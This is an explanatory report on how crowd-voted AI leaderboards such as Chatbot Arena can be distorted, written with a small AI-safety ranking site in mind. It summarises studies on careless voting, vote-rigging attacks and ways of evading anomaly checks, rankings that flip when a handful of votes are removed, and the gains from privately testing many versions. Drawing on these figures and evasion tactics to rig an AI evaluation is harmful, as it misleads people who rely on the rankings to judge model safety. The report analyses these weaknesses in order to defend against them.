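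A site can't find careless votes just by looking for disagreement, because careful voters can disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, and they judged qualities such as reasoning and organization separately. Agreement was still very low on Fleiss' kappa, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The highest of the 20 results was about 0.27, and five were below zero.

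Zhao and colleagues argue that honest disagreement between voters is not noise, because it suggests that two models are about equally good. To find careless voters, they suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models with other people's. This requires many votes per person, but Chatbot Arena's early users averaged fewer than three. They also suggest asking voters to give reasons, which would be especially useful on a safety site because the reasons might show whether a voter had noticed any danger.

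### A simulated attack

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that roughly a thousand hostile votes could alter Chatbot Arena's ranking if the site had no bot protection or similar defences. They tested this on an offline copy with about 1.7 million votes. They also worked on countermeasures with the site's developers, who at the time knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

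Even with the models' names hidden, the researchers could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a particular model had written an answer. In the simulation, six of the eight possible one-place moves among the top five models took fewer than 1,000 votes, though one took 3,125. Models with few votes were easier to move. Raising the lowest-ranked model in the test by four places took 381 votes, while raising the fifth-place model by four places took 3,127. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that hundreds of new votes can improve a model's rank in a similar simulation.

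Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that no defence would stop an attacker who can hire enough people, so they aim to make an attack expensive. Its cost is roughly

accounts needed × cost per account + actions × cost per action + a fixed cost for recognising the model

where an action is a vote or a battle that the attacker skips. Each defence raises a different part of the cost:

- requiring a login makes each account more expensive;
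- limiting how much each account can do forces an attacker to use more accounts;
- a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, makes each action more expensive.

A site can also look for voters whose choices differ from the usual pattern. An attacker can evade this check by voting for the higher-ranked model in every battle that doesn't involve the model they favor. The site could expose this by publishing slightly altered ratings, but that would also make the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

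Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, usage limits and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and further bot tests. Bot protection alone did not stop Zhao and colleagues, who got 100 automated battles past the live site's checks in October 2024. They voted only for ties to avoid favoring any model.

### Why small sites are more exposed

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, suggests that the number of bad votes needed to change the ranking grows roughly in proportion to the total. In simulated attacks on about 100,000 Arena votes, many models rose two or three places when bad votes made up less than 2% of the total. The same share of bad votes had about the same effect in datasets from a quarter to double the original size.

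On a site with 500 votes, 2% is ten votes. This is only a rough guide, because the smallest dataset in the study had far more than 500 votes and a short ranking has fewer places to climb. The share of bad votes needed to change the ranking also depends on how close the models are. A thousand votes were only 0.06% of the total in the earlier simulation, and Fleisig and colleagues found that hostile voting most easily moved models with many rivals just above them.

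Limits on voting also protect a small site less. If each account can cast ten votes a day, casting a thousand false votes in a day takes 100 accounts, but casting ten takes only one. A check for suspicious patterns may not have enough evidence to identify the voter before the ranking changes. With ten models instead of 129, a given model appears in one battle in five instead of one in 65, so a hostile voter waits far less time for it.

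People can also distort a ranking without casting dishonest votes. Fleisig and colleagues raised some models by up to 15 places by adding battles in a language that suited those models, without changing the votes. TSArena's visitors don't seem to write the prompts, so they would have little opportunity to do this, but visitors to Libra's Safety Arena do. Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving each group of prompts equal weight, so that flooding the site with one kind has less effect.

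### Removing two votes

A ranking can be fragile even if nobody has tampered with it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. In a Chatbot Arena dataset, removing two of 57,477 votes (about 0.003%) made the first- and second-place models, both versions of GPT-4, swap places.

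Removing two votes at random would almost never do this. The researchers had every vote and searched for the most influential ones. The two they found were losses by the second-placed model to much weaker rivals, ranked 43rd and 45th. In a Bradley-Terry fit, a vote's pull on a model's rating is the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. A loss to an equal rival pulls the rating down by 0.5, while a loss to a rival the model was predicted to beat 95% of the time pulls it down by 0.95.

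Other datasets needed larger shares:

| Dataset | Judges | Votes removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

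MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, had by far the most robust ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues think the likely reasons are its expert judges and carefully designed questions. The questions probably matter more than the experts, because the ranking was nearly as robust when an AI model did the judging. MT-bench also ranks only six models, so its top models may be further apart. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that replacing the public with experts would stabilise a safety ranking.

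An influential vote can still be correct. An AI model that reviewed the two Chatbot Arena votes called them atypical, and on a general site they may well have been mistakes. On a safety site, a surprising loss to a weak model could come from the one battle in which a usually careful model gave dangerous help. Deleting that vote would make the ranking look more consistent but hide the failure, so someone should read the answers before removing such a vote.

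The check took less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes, so a safety site could easily publish how many votes its first place depends on. When the imaginary site's models have eight votes each, that number could be one. If a model with five wins leads a model with four, and one of those five wins was against that rival, removing that vote leaves both models with four wins in seven votes.

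### Testing many versions and publishing the best

A developer can also benefit from chance without influencing any votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also has models on the site.

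One paper argues that keeping the highest-rated of several versions of a model inflates its score, because the highest of several uncertain ratings is likely to be a lucky one. Its estimates of the gain are inconsistent, at about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

In a small test on the real site, two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

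Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that the simulated gains came from an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It estimated the real gain at about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would fade as new votes arrived. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique of the simulation, also estimates the effect at a tenth of the claimed size. Arena also pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. With intervals that wide, a gap of 17 points or more would arise by chance about one time in four.

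Much of the disagreement comes down to the number of votes. If N equally good versions each have n votes against evenly matched opponents, the best one's rating is too high by about

c × 347/√n Elo points

where 347/√n is the standard error of one rating and c is the average height, in standard errors, of the luckiest of N results. For 2, 10 and 50 versions, c is about 0.56, 1.54 and 2.25.

| Votes per version | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
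|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69 | 189 | 276 |
| 100 | 20 | 53 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 17 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 10 | 14 |

If Arena's figure means 3,000 votes for each version, the formula gives 14 points, close to Arena's 11. With 100 votes each, the gain from ten versions would be 53 points. With eight votes each, it would be far larger, although the formula is very rough for so few votes. Arena's reassurance therefore depends on having thousands of votes and doesn't apply to a small safety site.

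If the site keeps a model's old votes, new votes reduce the bias only gradually. With n old votes and m new ones, n/(n + m) of the bias remains. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. If a model started with 3,000 votes and a bias of 11 points, about 7 points would remain when Arena removed the label.

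More votes would not remove a real difference between versions. Arena considers it good when testing helps a developer find its best model, which is reasonable as long as "best" means what readers think it means. On a safety site, a developer could choose the version with the refusals voters like most, even if another version gave dangerous help less often.

Publishing every result would not completely solve the problem. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can gain by openly submitting several copies of the same model, because each copy is another chance to reach first place by luck. With unlimited votes, the copies would all get the same rating and this advantage would disappear.

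The proposed remedy is to make each developer rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, the models involved all get the lowest of their scores. Suppose the developer of the two identical copies had ranked the one that scored 1,052 above the other. The votes would contradict this order, so both would get 1,052. The copy ranked first can never benefit from the other's luck, so a developer has little reason to submit a second copy.

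### Does shrinkage protect a category?

Shrinkage makes a category's win rate harder to move with a few false votes. Suppose a model has eight votes in each of 12 categories, 96 in total, and the site adds k = 20 imaginary votes at the model's global win rate. Changing one jailbreak vote directly moves the displayed jailbreak win rate by 1/28, or 3.6 points, compared with 12.5 points without shrinkage.

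But the same vote also changes the global rate by 1/96, or about 1.04 points. The global rate has 20/28 of the weight in every category, so all 12 displayed rates move by another 0.74 points. The total change across the categories is

3.57 + 12 × 0.744 = 12.5 points

which is exactly the change that one category would have shown without shrinkage. In this example, shrinkage spreads the damage over the whole table without reducing the total. A hard fallback does the same, because all 12 categories show the global rate and each moves by 1.04 points.

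This lets false votes in one category improve a model's score in another, where a check of the votes would find no tampering. The model in the earlier example had won two of its eight jailbreak votes and 65% of its votes overall, so the site displayed a jailbreak win rate of 53.6%. If hostile voters turned ten of its losses in other categories into wins, its overall win rate would rise to about 75% and its displayed jailbreak win rate to about 61%.

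A few bad votes would have much less effect on a global rating based on millions of general chat votes, but such a rating is a poor guide to safety. A small site would do better to limit how much any one person can contribute to its own global rating.
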